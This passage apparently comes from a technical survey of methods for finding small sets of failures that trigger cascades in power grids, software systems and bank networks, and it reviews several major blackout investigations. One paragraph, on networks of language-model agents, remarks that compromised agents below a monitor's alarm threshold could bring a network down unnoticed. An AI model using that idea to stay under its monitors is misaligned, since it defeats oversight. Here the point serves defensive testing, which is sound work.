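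Mai and colleagues tested the method on standard grids with 14 to 118 nodes, in 200 operating conditions for each grid. In the 118-node grid, they generated 200 sets of 2 to 15 outages per condition. The 50 worst had an average severity of about 430, compared with about 250 for the 50 worst of 200 random sets. The averages over all 200 were about 310 for the generated sets and 130 for the random ones. These averages leave out cases where the AC calculation found no solution, about 14% of the generated sets in this grid, and some of those may be the most serious failures.

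The results show that the model is better than chance at finding severe sets, but they do not show that it finds small ones. Larger sets tend to do more damage, and the method does not favour a pair over a set of 15 or remove unnecessary members. The first neural network is also trained only on single outages, so it may give low scores to lines that are dangerous only when they fail together. The diffusion model would then be trained on few sets of such lines.

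The new method is much faster than a full check only for larger sets of outages. In the 39-node grid, checking every set of six outages took over three hours, while the new method produced its shortlist in about half a second. Checking every pair took less than three seconds and missed nothing.

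## Searching with a simulator as a black box

Many systems have no equivalent of the power-flow equations, so nobody can calculate in advance how a few hundred cloud services or a group of language-model agents will respond to three failures. But researchers can often run the system or a simulation of it, and black-box search needs nothing else. It picks a set of failures, runs the simulator, checks whether the system collapsed, and uses the result to choose the next set. The best tests of black-box search still come from power grids, where researchers can compare its results with a check of every pair of failures.

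### Random Chemistry

Eppstein and Hines (2012), in *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, start with a set that is far too large and shrink it. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had suggested the same approach for finding a few molecules that react together in a large mixture. The method has three steps:

1. Fail 80 randomly chosen components at once. If the system survives, try another 80. After 20 unsuccessful tries, double the size of the set.
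2. Test random subsets half as large until one still causes a collapse, then repeat from that subset. The sizes run 80, 40, 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5, with gentler cuts near the end. If 20 subsets in a row fail to cause a collapse, give up and start again.
3. Remove the last few members one at a time, leaving out any that the collapse doesn't need.

The search is fast because it starts with a large set. Suppose a network of 1,000 agents has one dangerous pair and no other harmful failures. Testing pairs in random order would take about 250,000 simulations on average. But a random set of 320 agents contains both members of the pair about one time in ten, and a random half of such a set keeps both about one time in four. Finding the pair this way takes fewer than 50 simulations on average, including the failed tries. With 2,000 agents and a starting set of 640, the search needs one more halving,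 or about four more simulations. The number of simulations grows with the logarithm of the network's size, or O(log n), while the number of pairs grows with the square of the size.

Larger trigger sets are harder to keep intact. A random half of 80 components contains all five members of a given set only about once in 37 tries, so 20 tries will usually fail. The method is therefore much better at finding pairs and triples than sets of five.

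Eppstein and Hines tested it on the Polish grid model with 2,896 branches, after raising 12 line limits so that no single outage caused a collapse. Their simulator disconnects overloaded lines one after another and recalculates the DC power flows each time. They counted the grid as collapsed once at least 10% of its nodes were disconnected from the largest remaining part. They preferred this to measuring lost load because the load lost after a grid splits depends heavily on automatic controls and operators, which the simulator represents only crudely.

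The 735,500 successful runs produced 148,243 different minimal trigger sets. The table shows the average number of simulations needed to find one set, alongside the number random search would need.

| Outages in the set | Different sets found | Simulations per find | Simulations with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 336 | 151 | 12,476 |
| 3 | 25,059 | 251 | about 150,000 |
| 4 | 95,677 | 471 | unknown |
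| 5 | 27,171 | 1,884 | unknown |

The list of 336 pairs is almost certainly complete, since the last 700,000 or so successful runs found no new ones. Most of the sets of four or five outages that the search was finding when it ended were still new, so those lists are far from complete.

The advantage is smaller for someone who wants every dangerous pair. When a blackout is defined as losing 5% of load, this grid has 540 dangerous pairs. The search took 5,090 finds, many of them repeats, to discover them all. At about 150 simulations per find, that is roughly 760,000 simulations, compared with 4.2 million for checking every pair. The full check also proves that no pair is missing, which random search can't do.

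### What overload screening misses

In these results, predicted overloads were a poor guide to cascades. Eppstein and Hines used line outage distribution factors, quick estimates that many operators rely on, to look for pairs of lines whose loss would overload another line. They found 186,428 pairs, but only 220 led to a collapse in the simulator. The other 116 pairs that caused a collapse split the grid, and the factors give no value in that case. A screen for overloads would therefore have listed almost entirely false alarms and missed a third of the dangerous pairs.

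Ignoring lines that carry little power is also risky, because a large line and one or two minor ones can be dangerous together. Leaving out every branch carrying less than 50 megawatts would have missed 12% of the dangerous pairs, 49% of the triples and 83% of the sets of five that the search found.

Only 192 of the 2,896 branches belonged to any dangerous pair, and one branch belonged to 112 of the 336 dangerous pairs. The number of pairs per branch roughly followed a power law, meaning that most branches appeared in few or no pairs and a handful appeared in many. Larger sets were also concentrated in a few branches, but less strongly. No branch was in more than 17% of the triples or 6% of the sets of four, so a list of the worst branches for pairs becomes less useful as the number of outages grows.

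The results of a black-box search depend on the simulator. Hines, Dobson and colleagues (2013), in *“Dual Graph” and “Random Chemistry” Methods for Cascading Failure Analysis*, ran every pair and triple of outages in a 30-node grid through two models. One used power flows, while in the other a line failed once enough of the lines touching it had failed. They tuned the second model to give cascades of similar size, and the two distributions of sizes looked similar. But for a given set of outages, the lines that failed next were almost never the same in both models. A black-box search would probably return quite different trigger sets from the two models, and its output would not show which to believe.

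### How many sets remain unfound

Repeat finds give a rough idea of how many sets are still missing. Suppose m trigger sets of a given size exist, the search has found i of them, and all are equally likely to turn up next. The next find is then new with probability (m − i)/m, so a new set takes Δ = m/(m − i) finds on average. Solving for m gives

m = iΔ / (Δ − 1).

If a search has found 300 pairs and only about one in ten of its finds is now new, there are probably about 333 pairs in total. Eppstein and Hines estimated 338 pairs and 26,900 triples this way.

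They later withdrew the formula's assumption that all trigger sets are equally likely to turn up. In *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, they and two colleagues report that the search under-samples the sets containing the most dangerous combinations of branches. This is probably because a starting set that includes a very dangerous branch often contains several trigger sets, while each run returns only one. When some sets are harder to find than others, repeats appear sooner, so the formula underestimates the total.

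The paper instead gives a range for the number of dangerous triples in an artificial model of the western US grid with 12,706 branches. The lower bound comes from a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If n₁ sets have turned up exactly once and n₂ exactly twice, the method adds n₁²/(2n₂) to the number already found. For the upper bound, the researchers took the pair of branches that appeared in the most triples and tested it with every possible third branch to find what share of that pair's triples the search had found. That share is unusually low, so applying it to all triples overestimates the total. The resulting range is 200,000 to 290,000 dangerous triples, compared with only 564 dangerous pairs.

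### From trigger sets to risk

A long list of trigger sets is more useful with an estimate of how much each one matters. The standard method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws outages at random according to their probability and averages the sizes of the blackouts that follow, but nearly all the simulations are wasted on harmless outages. Rezaei and colleagues instead used Random Chemistry to collect trigger sets. They multiplied each set's probability by the size of its blackout, added up the results and scaled the total to allow for sets not yet found.

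Random Chemistry was at least a hundred times faster than Monte Carlo sampling. After a million simulations of the Polish grid, Monte Carlo sampling put the average loss from large blackouts between 44.5 and 62.8 kilowatts, with 95% confidence, while Random Chemistry put it between 50.1 and 50.4. These averages are tiny because large blackouts are rare. After 20 million simulations the two estimates were close, at 50.3 and 50.5, so Random Chemistry's simplifying assumptions seem to have introduced little error. The sums also show which branches contribute most to the risk, which helps in choosing what to protect.

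Both estimates assumed that outages are independent, and that assumption matters much more than the choice of method. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* repeated the calculation with nearby lines more likely to fail together. Even a fairly weak correlation, 0.15 for lines in the same place and less with distance, raised the risk in the Polish grid almost sixfold. Triples' share of the risk rose from under 1% to about 9% in the Polish grid, and from 3–5% to 16–24% in the western US model. The Polish distances are guesses, since the real locations of the lines aren't public, but dangerous pairs were much closer together than harmless ones in both models. Checking only pairs may be good enough for independent failures, but is harder to defend when one cause can take out several components.

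### Group testing, and failures that stop a cascade

Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*, pointed out that Random Chemistry is a form of group testing. Robert Dorfman proposed group testing during the Second World War as a cheaper way to screen soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood from several soldiers and test the mixture once. If the test was negative, no one in the group was infected, so only positive groups needed more tests. Trigger sets are harder to find than infected soldiers because only a combination of members makes the test positive.

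Clarfeld and Eppstein adapted a more systematic group-testing method, which they call SIGHT. It shuffles the components of a set that causes a blackout, then uses binary search to find the shortest opening stretch that still causes one. The last component in that stretch must belong to a trigger set, so SIGHT keeps it and searches the earlier components for the rest of that set.

On the western US model, SIGHT needed fewer simulations per find than Random Chemistry (a median of 56 compared with 68) but took longer (149 seconds compared with 134). Simulating a blackout took up to 29 times as long as simulating a harmless set, and SIGHT simulated more blackouts. Because harmless sets were quicker to simulate, both methods were fastest with starting sets of only 96 outages, although 97% of those sets caused no blackout. Random Chemistry ran nearly twice as fast with 96 outages as with the 320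 used before. Since the search with the fewest simulations is not always the fastest, anyone applying these methods to a new system should measure how long each kind of simulation takes.

Shrinking a large set works only if a set that contains a trigger set usually triggers a collapse too. This isn't always true in a grid. Extra outages can cut off part of the network before the cascade reaches it, and engineers sometimes split a grid deliberately to do this. Random Chemistry still works fairly well, because it draws another subset. SIGHT is more likely to keep a component it doesn't need, and about 11% of its pairs were first found inside a larger set.

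For the same reason, a search that removes members one at a time can stop at a set that still contains a smaller trigger set. Later versions of Random Chemistry therefore test all pairs among the last five outages, then all triples, and so on.

The assumption could fail much more seriously in a network with automatic defenses. Suppose a monitoring system isolates all agents once ten of them misbehave. Every random set of 80 compromised agents would set off the alarm, so the search would find no trigger set, even if two agents could bring the network down unnoticed. The search would have to start with sets too small to set off the alarm.

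### The same search in software

Safety engineers have long looked for minimal trigger sets under another name. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that connects component failures to the failure of the whole system through "and" and "or" gates, and call the minimal trigger sets its minimal cut sets. Suppose a service fails when both of its servers are down, and each server goes down if it breaks or if their shared power supply fails. The service then fails if

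(server 1 or power) and (server 2 or power).

Multiplying this out gives four sets: {server 1, server 2}, {server 1, power}, {power, server 2} and {power}. Dropping the sets that contain a smaller set leaves {power} and {server 1, server 2}. This method takes no simulation, but someone has to know how failures combine. If the engineers forget that the servers share a power supply, the analysis will miss the most dangerous failure.

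A programmer with a crashing program usually has the opposite problem of knowing a large input that causes the failure but not which part of it matters. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) automates the search for that part with a method called delta debugging. The method splits the input in two and tests each half. If one half still causes the crash, it continues with that half. Otherwise, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, tests each piece alone, then tests the input with each piece left out. It stops when removing any one of the remaining items makes the crash disappear.

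One of their examples was a web page of 896 lines that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Delta debugging reduced it to a single HTML tag in 57 tests. In another case, it reduced the 95 user actions that preceded a crash to three. The result is not always the smallest possible input, and Zeller and Hildebrandt note that finding the smallest by testing alone would mean trying every subset. Delta debugging also differs from Random Chemistry in that it starts from a known failure and returns one explanation for it, so it doesn't show how many other trigger sets exist.

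Lineage-driven fault injection, which Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein introduced in 2015, starts from a correct result instead. It records how the system produced that result and works out which failures would have prevented it. If a user's data survived because servers A and B both held copies, the method tries failing A and B together. If the data still survives, perhaps because the system had made another copy on C, the method adds this to its record and tries failing all three. It doesn't need to test failures that couldn't have affected the result.

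In their talk *Monkeys in Lab Coats II*, Alvaro and Andrus describe a trial of this approach at Netflix. About 100 services could each work or fail, which gave about 2^100 possible combinations. The team ran 200 experiments and found 11 critical bugs. The approach requires more than a pure black box because the system has to record which services contributed to each response, but many large software systems already do this.

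Both methods can find only failures that the available tests can produce. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2025) looks for cascades that no single test would trigger. It injects one fault at a time into a system's existing tests and compares each run with a normal one to find what else goes wrong. If fault 1 causes fault 2 in one test, and fault 2 causes fault 1 in another, it joins the two steps into a possible self-sustaining loop. Before joining them, it checks that the program reached the shared fault in a similar way in both tests, because the steps might otherwise need conditions that can't occur together.

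CSnake found one of the loops in HBase, a distributed database. Heavy load made some servers too slow to take on new data, so the system excluded them. With fewer than three servers left, the component that assigns data to servers failed, and the system kept retrying, which added to the load. To find this loop, CSnake combined the results of three separate tests, none of which could have produced the whole loop.

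Qian and colleagues found 15 new bugs of this kind across five widely used systems. Developers have confirmed five and fixed two. Injecting a single fault and watching whether it came back would have missed 11 of the 15. The tool also raised many false alarms. Only 17 of the 121 groups of loops it reported were real, counting two bugs twice because they appeared in two versions of the same system. Many of the others were slowdowns that developers already knew about and accepted. Joining separate observations seems a promising way to find cascades in agent networks too, but someone would have to confirm each chain by running it from start to finish.

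### When the simulator is random

Distributed software doesn't behave identically every time, so Qian and colleagues ran each experiment five times. Some grid simulators are also random. *Network Cascade Vulnerability using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2023) looks for changes to line limits that make cascades worse. Its simulator includes random fluctuations in generation and demand, so it judges each change by statistics from many runs.

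A language-model agent can respond differently to the same messages, so one run can't show whether a set of compromised agents causes a collapse often enough, say half the time, to count as a trigger set. The tester has to estimate the rate from many runs.

The figures that follow are an illustration, not measurements. If a set causes a collapse with probability p, the standard error of the estimate from N independent runs is

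√(p(1 − p)/N).

With 200 runs and p near one half, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within seven points of the true value. Testing 30 sets with 200 runs each takes 6,000 runs. On the Polish grid, Random Chemistry needed about 75 tests to find each trigger set. If it needed as many on a network of agents, finding one set would take 15,000 runs, each of which might involve hundreds of calls to a language model.

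Using only ten runs per set raises the standard error to about 16 points. A set that causes a collapse 30% of the time would then reach the cut-off of one half about 15% of the time. Random Chemistry is much more likely to accept such a set, because it tries up to 20 subsets at each size and takes the first that passes. If all 20 had a true rate of 30%, there would be a 96% chance that at least one would pass, and the search would then continue shrinking a set that isn't a trigger set. A trigger set can also fail a test by chance. A single failure of this kind near the end of the search can make an unnecessary agent look essential, and the reported set will be too large.

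Picking the worst set from a long list also exaggerates the danger. If 30 sets each cause a collapse half the time and each gets ten runs, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will cause eight or more collapses. A tester who reported that set's collapse rate as 80% would be overstating its true rate of 50%, because the extra collapses were due to chance.

A defender can save runs by giving each set 20 runs, dropping those with fewer than five collapses, and testing the rest with 200 new runs each. A set that causes a collapse half the time has less than a 1% chance of being dropped. If 25 of the 30 sets are dropped, the total is 1,600 runs instead of 6,000. Estimating collapse rates from only the new runs also avoids the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst results. But this plan is more likely than not to drop a set that causes a collapse a fifth of the time, so a defender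 who worries about such sets needs more runs at the start.

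## What investigations of major blackouts show about screening

To screen a grid, an operator takes a model of its current or expected state, simulates each outage on a list, and checks whether anything then exceeds its limits. In N-1 screening, the list contains single components and usually a few pairs and larger groups that engineers consider credible. Screening can fail to warn of a blackout because the trigger isn't on the list, the model starts from the wrong state, the model leaves out the way the failure spreads, or nobody runs the check. Official investigations have found examples of all four.

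### North America, 14 August 2003

About 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power on 14 August 2003. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its final report (2004). A large generating unit near Cleveland had shut down early that afternoon, but at 15:05 the grid in northern Ohio could still have survived any one of more than 800 outages.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and short-circuited, although they were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated limits. Their power moved to smaller lines, which began to fail too. Soon after 16:05, a protective relay disconnected a fourth 345-kilovolt line because heavy load and low voltage had produced the same readings as a short circuit. The rest of the cascade took about seven minutes.

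The first line was one of the 800 outages, and the grid survived its loss. A search over sets of three might have found the full trigger, but would have rated it very unlikely under the usual assumption that outages are independent. Untrimmed trees made all three failures more likely, and each loss put more power on the remaining lines, which made them sag further.

Operators had 26 minutes between the first loss and the second, so they didn't need to foresee all three losses together. N-1 practice requires them to reassess the grid after each loss and restore its safety margin. But the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had failed at 14:14 without the operators noticing, and the company did not routinely run contingency analysis. The regional coordinator's program for estimating the state of the grid was also not working for most of the afternoon, because it lacked correct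 information about which lines were in service. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy had broken the rule to return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes. It also concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the blackout.

### Europe, 4 November 2006

A single line triggered the 2006 blackout, and the operator had not done the calculation that would have shown the danger. According to the final report (2007) by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, the German operator E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off a double 380-kilovolt line over the River Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. It brought the switching forward by about three hours, to the evening of 4 November, and relied on its staff's judgement that the grid would still be N-1 secure, which UCTE found was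 wrong.

Power shifted to other lines, including one that connected E.ON Netz to its neighbour RWE. RWE's end of that line had a lower protection limit, which E.ON Netz's staff did not take into account. At 22:10 they changed the connections inside a substation, expecting to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amperes. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, and the line disconnected within seconds. Other lines then disconnected, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. Any N-1 list for the area would have included that line, and a simulation would have shown that the change would increase the current.

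### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal was Europe's most severe in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarizes the panel's final report and describes the blackout as the first of its kind, in which generators disconnected in a chain as voltage rose.

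Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless generators and other equipment absorb it. If the voltage rises too far, protective devices disconnect generators to prevent damage. If those generators were absorbing reactive power, losing them raises the voltage further, which can disconnect more generators.

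According to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, voltages began to oscillate at 12:03. The swings lasted almost five minutes and reached 30 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network. Red Eléctrica traced the oscillation to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspected a fault in its controls. A second large oscillation began at 12:19. Operators responded to both by reconnecting transmission lines and cutting exports to France and Portugal. They also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had lowered the voltage.

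All these measures tended to raise the voltage, which began to climb at 12:22. Operators started switching reactors back on and asked a gas plant to start up, but the plant needed an hour and a half to do so.

Slides from the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), give the final sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
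| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three groups of plants produced about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of the Spanish demand that went unserved seconds later. Automatic systems then cut off customers, the standard defence when a grid has too little generation, but this could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Cutting them off may have made the overvoltage worse, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the American research institute EPRI.

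#### Whether the grid was N-1 secure

According to the trade publication Digital Substation's summary of the panel's report, all the operators' coordination calculations showed the grid as N-1 secure that morning. Red Eléctrica also says the grid was in good order at noon, and attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that went beyond the N-1 criterion. In a statement issued with its report, Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed plants that disconnected when they shouldn't have and conventional generators that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

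The panel also found that some generators had not met the requirements, but it gave more weight to weaknesses in the rules and equipment. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less, regardless of the voltage. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

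Others dispute that the grid was in good order beforehand. EPRI notes that voltages at several sites had risen above the normal range during the morning, and that fewer power stations were scheduled to control voltage than on any other day that year. It also counted over 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review and, like Red Eléctrica, have an interest in where the blame falls. A study commissioned by the Spanish utilities' association blames Red Eléctrica for having too little capacity to absorb reactive power (Strategic Energy, *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report*, 2025). The Spanish government's inquiry found fault with both Red Eléctrica and the power companies (Giorgi, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, 2025). A British academic review, UKERC's *Reflections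 From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), concludes that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

Whether the trigger went beyond N-1 depends on what counts as a failure. If each plant that broke the rules counts as a separate failure, the trigger set was large and no contingency list would have included it. If weak voltage control counts as part of the grid's state that day, the trigger may have been as small as the loss of one transformer at 12:32:57, which the panel links to a rise in voltage. But the voltage was already climbing, so a different small disturbance might have had the same effect.

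#### What a search could have found

Most of the search methods developed for grids use the DC power-flow equations, which treat voltages as fixed and so can't represent overvoltage. These methods could not have found this cascade, however many outages they combined. Such a model would probably have shown the grid becoming safer as operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, since both tend to relieve overloads.

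A full AC calculation includes voltage, but it also requires assumptions about how the plants will behave. Red Eléctrica assumed in its daily calculations that all of them would follow the rules. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements, and some relays measured voltage far from the point where the plant joined the grid. EPRI describes how this can happen at substations that collect power from several renewable plants. Their transformers adjust to voltage changes with a delay, so a fast rise can push voltage on the plants' side above its limit while the 400-kilovolt side is still within range.

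Red Eléctrica also had an incomplete view of the grid. Around 12:22, demand on the transmission network seemed to jump by 845 megawatts, mostly because small generators that the operator could not observe, including rooftop solar panels, had stopped producing. The speed of the collapse was another problem. According to the part of the panel's report reproduced in a 2026 post on the blog gruizlegal, voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds. Europe's official incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

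### North Macedonia, 18 May 2025

Three weeks later, high voltage caused a smaller blackout in North Macedonia, even though the previous day's forecast had predicted the voltage quite accurately. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) describes a mild spring night with low demand, when voltages on the country's 400-kilovolt network approached 450 kilovolts, above the normal limit of 420. Between 02:26 and 04:59, overvoltage protection disconnected the transformers that feed the 110-kilovolt network, which supplies all the country's customers. Operators reconnected two of them, but both tripped again and further attempts failed. The 110-kilovolt network then lost power, cutting off about 485 megawatts of demand, while the 400-kilovolt network kept operating.

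The regional coordination centre had simulated the grid the day before and found it N-1 secure for power flows. The same simulation predicted that at 04:30 voltages would exceed 447 kilovolts at all five of the country's 400-kilovolt substations. But the results sent to MEPSO, the national operator, listed only overloads. MEPSO could have asked for the voltage results but had not, so they remained in a separate file.

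MEPSO had also failed to supply a model of its grid for that day, so the centre used one from five days earlier. This hardly affected the voltage forecast, which was within three kilovolts of the measured value at one substation in Skopje. But the older model wrongly showed one 110-kilovolt line in service, which caused the screening to miss a possible overload. With the correct model, which MEPSO supplied later, a fault at the Bitola substation, which never happened, would have loaded another line to 130% of its limit at 04:30. The original run had listed no overloads at that hour.

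High voltage alone disconnected the first transformers, so this cascade needed no outside failure to start. In effect, the smallest trigger set was empty. A search that assumes the grid is stable until something fails would miss such a case. Removing components could also make the grid safer. MEPSO had already switched off one 400-kilovolt line to lower the voltage, and it disconnected two lines to neighbouring countries while restoring supply.

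### Outages that happen together

Real outages tend to cluster, though most grid searches treat them as independent. Zhou, Dobson and Wang (2022) studied 19 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs a large grid in the north-western United States, in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs*. They counted lines that failed within the same minute as failing together, and looked only at the outages that began each sequence of failures. The table compares the patterns in the first 14 years with those expected if every set of lines were equally likely to fail.

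| Lines out | Pattern | Share expected by chance | Share of actual outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both meet at one substation | 1.5% | 81% |
| 3 | All meet at one substation | 0.02% | 58% |
| 3 | Connected in a row | 0.03% | 14% |
| 3 | Two meet at a substation, the third is elsewhere | 4.4% | 24% |

Zhou and colleagues call a pattern a contingency motif if it occurs more than ten times as often as expected by chance. The patterns in the first three rows of the table meet this definition.

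Lines that meet at a substation can fail together when, for example, lightning strikes a shared tower, a circuit breaker sticks, or a fault occurs in the conductors that join them. Another possible cause is a hidden failure, which is a defect in protection equipment that has no effect until another event exposes it. For example, a relay with the wrong setting may work normally for years and then disconnect a healthy line when a neighbouring line fails. Investigators sometimes find warnings of such problems afterwards. About 90 minutes before the Iberian blackout, railway transformers at two substations disconnected although the transmission voltage was within its permitted range, and Red Eléctrica now regards this as a prelude to the blackout.

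To build a better contingency list, Zhou and colleagues drew sets of lines at random, with probabilities that matched the records. They first drew the number of lines, then the pattern, then how far apart the lines were, and finally a set that matched all three. A list of 3,000 sets drawn this way included about 70% of the multiple outages in the next five years, compared with about 4% for a random list of the same size. With 10,000 sets, the figures were 82% and 10%.

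This is a large gain for a method that needs only records that utilities already keep. But the list shows only which outages are likely, so each set must still be simulated to find out whether it is dangerous. The list would also have helped little in the four blackouts. The three tree contacts near Cleveland in 2003 were many minutes apart, so under the same-minute rule that sequence of line failures began with a single line. The list contains only transmission lines, while the Iberian cascade spread through generators and the North Macedonian one through transformers.

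### How much N-1 screening is worth

The blackouts of 2003 and 2006 are weak evidence against N-1 screening, because the operators did not follow it properly. FirstEnergy did not restore its safety margin, and E.ON Netz did not calculate whether it had one. In North Macedonia the check was too narrow, but operators also had a clearer warning, because voltage had exceeded even the short-term limit of 440 kilovolts almost daily since mid-April. The panel named operation above the limits as a root cause.

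The Iberian blackout is the strongest case against relying on N-1 results, since the grid was secure according to the coordination calculations. But it mainly shows that a grid can pass a check on power flows while its voltage control is failing. Voltage studies with realistic plant models would probably have been more useful than a longer list of outages.

Blackout reports are also a biased sample, because investigators don't write about blackouts that screening prevented. The forecast for North Macedonia on 18 May contained a typical warning. At 08:30, the loss of one line between Albania and Montenegro would load a smaller Albanian line to 98% of its limit, which just meets the N-1 criterion. If a line between Kosovo and Montenegro also failed, the load would reach 147%. An operator who sees this result can change the flows in advance, and if both lines then fail without further damage,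 few people will hear about it.

Multiple outages are far more common than major blackouts. The Bonneville records include 542 cases in 14 years, or about 39 a year, in which two to four lines failed together. UKERC also judges that operators mostly keep their grids secure. These observations don't show how much screening contributes, since spare capacity and automatic protection also help. A better test would require knowing how often screening led operators to act and what would have happened if they hadn't, but the blackout reports don't contain that information.

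Even when operators apply N-1 security correctly, it covers only one loss at a time and assumes they can restore the margin before the next. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line, and generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly a couple of minutes later. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that the combination led to growing overloads. The N-k searches described earlier are well suited to cases like this, because the DC equations can represent overloads and the trigger had only two parts. But the search would have to combine line failures with losses of generation, because a list of line pairs alone would have missed this trigger.

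## Bank balance-sheet data and the search for systemically critical institutions

When a bank defaults, the banks that lent to it get back less than it owes them. Their assets shrink but their debts don't, so the loss comes out of their capital, which is the difference between the two. If their capital can't cover the loss, they default too. Regulators collect balance sheets and sometimes records of individual loans, so they can calculate cascades of defaults in some detail.

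### Two defaults that are dangerous only together

Suppose bank C has capital of 10 and has lent 6 each to banks A and B. The three banks have no other links, and a cascade counts as system-wide if all three end up in default.

If A defaults and C recovers nothing, C loses 6 and survives with capital of 4. The same happens if only B defaults. If both default, C loses 12 and fails, so {A, B} is a minimal trigger set. C owes nothing to A or B, so its default harms neither. Ranking the banks individually by how many further defaults each causes gives all three a score of zero.

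The result depends heavily on how much C gets back. With 50% recovery, the joint loss is 6 and C survives, so {A, B} is no longer a trigger set. A recovery rate of about 17% is enough to save C. Bankruptcies can take years to settle, so some models, including the one in *Systemic-risk-efficient asset allocation* (2018), assume no recovery in the short run. The same pair of banks can therefore be a trigger set over a week but not over five years.

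### Calculating what each bank can pay

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, work out recovery from what the defaulting banks have left. Let d(i) be the total that bank i owes, e(i) its assets outside the network, and Π(j,i) the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. The payments p then satisfy

p(i) = min( d(i), e(i) + Σ Π(j,i) p(j) ),

where the sum runs over all the other banks j. Each bank either pays in full or divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them.

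The equation is circular because what one bank can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and that under mild conditions there is only one. Their algorithm starts with every bank paying in full and finds the banks that can't. It recalculates payments with those banks in default, checks whether the lower payments push any others into default, and repeats until no new defaults appear. Each round adds at least one default, so a network of n banks needs at most n rounds.

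In the example, if A and B each have outside assets of 3 left, each pays 3 and C survives. If they have nothing left, C defaults. The definition of a trigger set therefore has to include how badly each bank fails as well as which banks fail.

### Losses before default

Under the Eisenberg-Noe equation, a bank that has lost 6 of its 10 units of capital still pays its debts in full, so its creditors lose nothing. In practice, they may consider their loans to the bank worth less, because it is now closer to default. *DebtRank: Too Central to Fail?* (2012), by Battiston and colleagues, introduced a method that passes these losses on to creditors.

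DebtRank tracks h(j), the share of its original capital that bank j has lost. If bank i owes A(i,j) to bank j, which has capital E(j), the impact of i on j is W(i,j) = min(1, A(i,j)/E(j)). *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the recursion in its current form:

h(j, t+1) = min( 1, h(j, t) + Σ W(i,j) [h(i, t) − h(i, t−1)] ).

At each step, every bank passes on whatever it lost in the step before. The DebtRank of a group S is the sum of the final losses h(j), each weighted by the bank's economic importance, such as its share of all interbank lending. Many studies subtract the initial losses of S to count only the damage to other banks.

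*Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) explains that in the original version of DebtRank, each bank passed on losses only once. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues derived the rule from balance-sheet accounting in *DebtRank* (2015) and dropped this restriction, which had led to underestimates in some networks.

An example with two banks shows the difference. Each has capital of 10 and has lent the other 5. The first loses 1 on an outside investment.

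| Rule | Final loss at the first bank | Final loss at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg-Noe | 1.00 | 0 |
| Original DebtRank | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| DebtRank with repeated losses | 1.33 | 0.67 |

DebtRank assumes that when a bank loses 10% of its capital, loans to it lose 10% of their value. That seems too large a markdown for a bank that will almost certainly repay. Eisenberg-Noe ignores any fall in a loan's value before default, so the right markdown is probably between the two.

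In the three-bank example, A and B each have a DebtRank of 0.6, C has 0, and {A, B} has 1. This is better than a ranking that gives every bank zero, but DebtRank can still rank the wrong pairs highest. Fifty separate copies of the example would contain 100 borrowers and 50 lenders. Of the 4,950 pairs of borrowers, only the 50 that share a lender can make a lender fail. Each of those pairs has a DebtRank of 0.020, while a pair with different lenders has 0.024, although neither lender fails. The pairs that cause a failure score lower because DebtRank caps each bank's loss at its capital, which leaves out the part of the loss that pushes a lender into default. A search for trigger sets should therefore count defaults as well as total losses.

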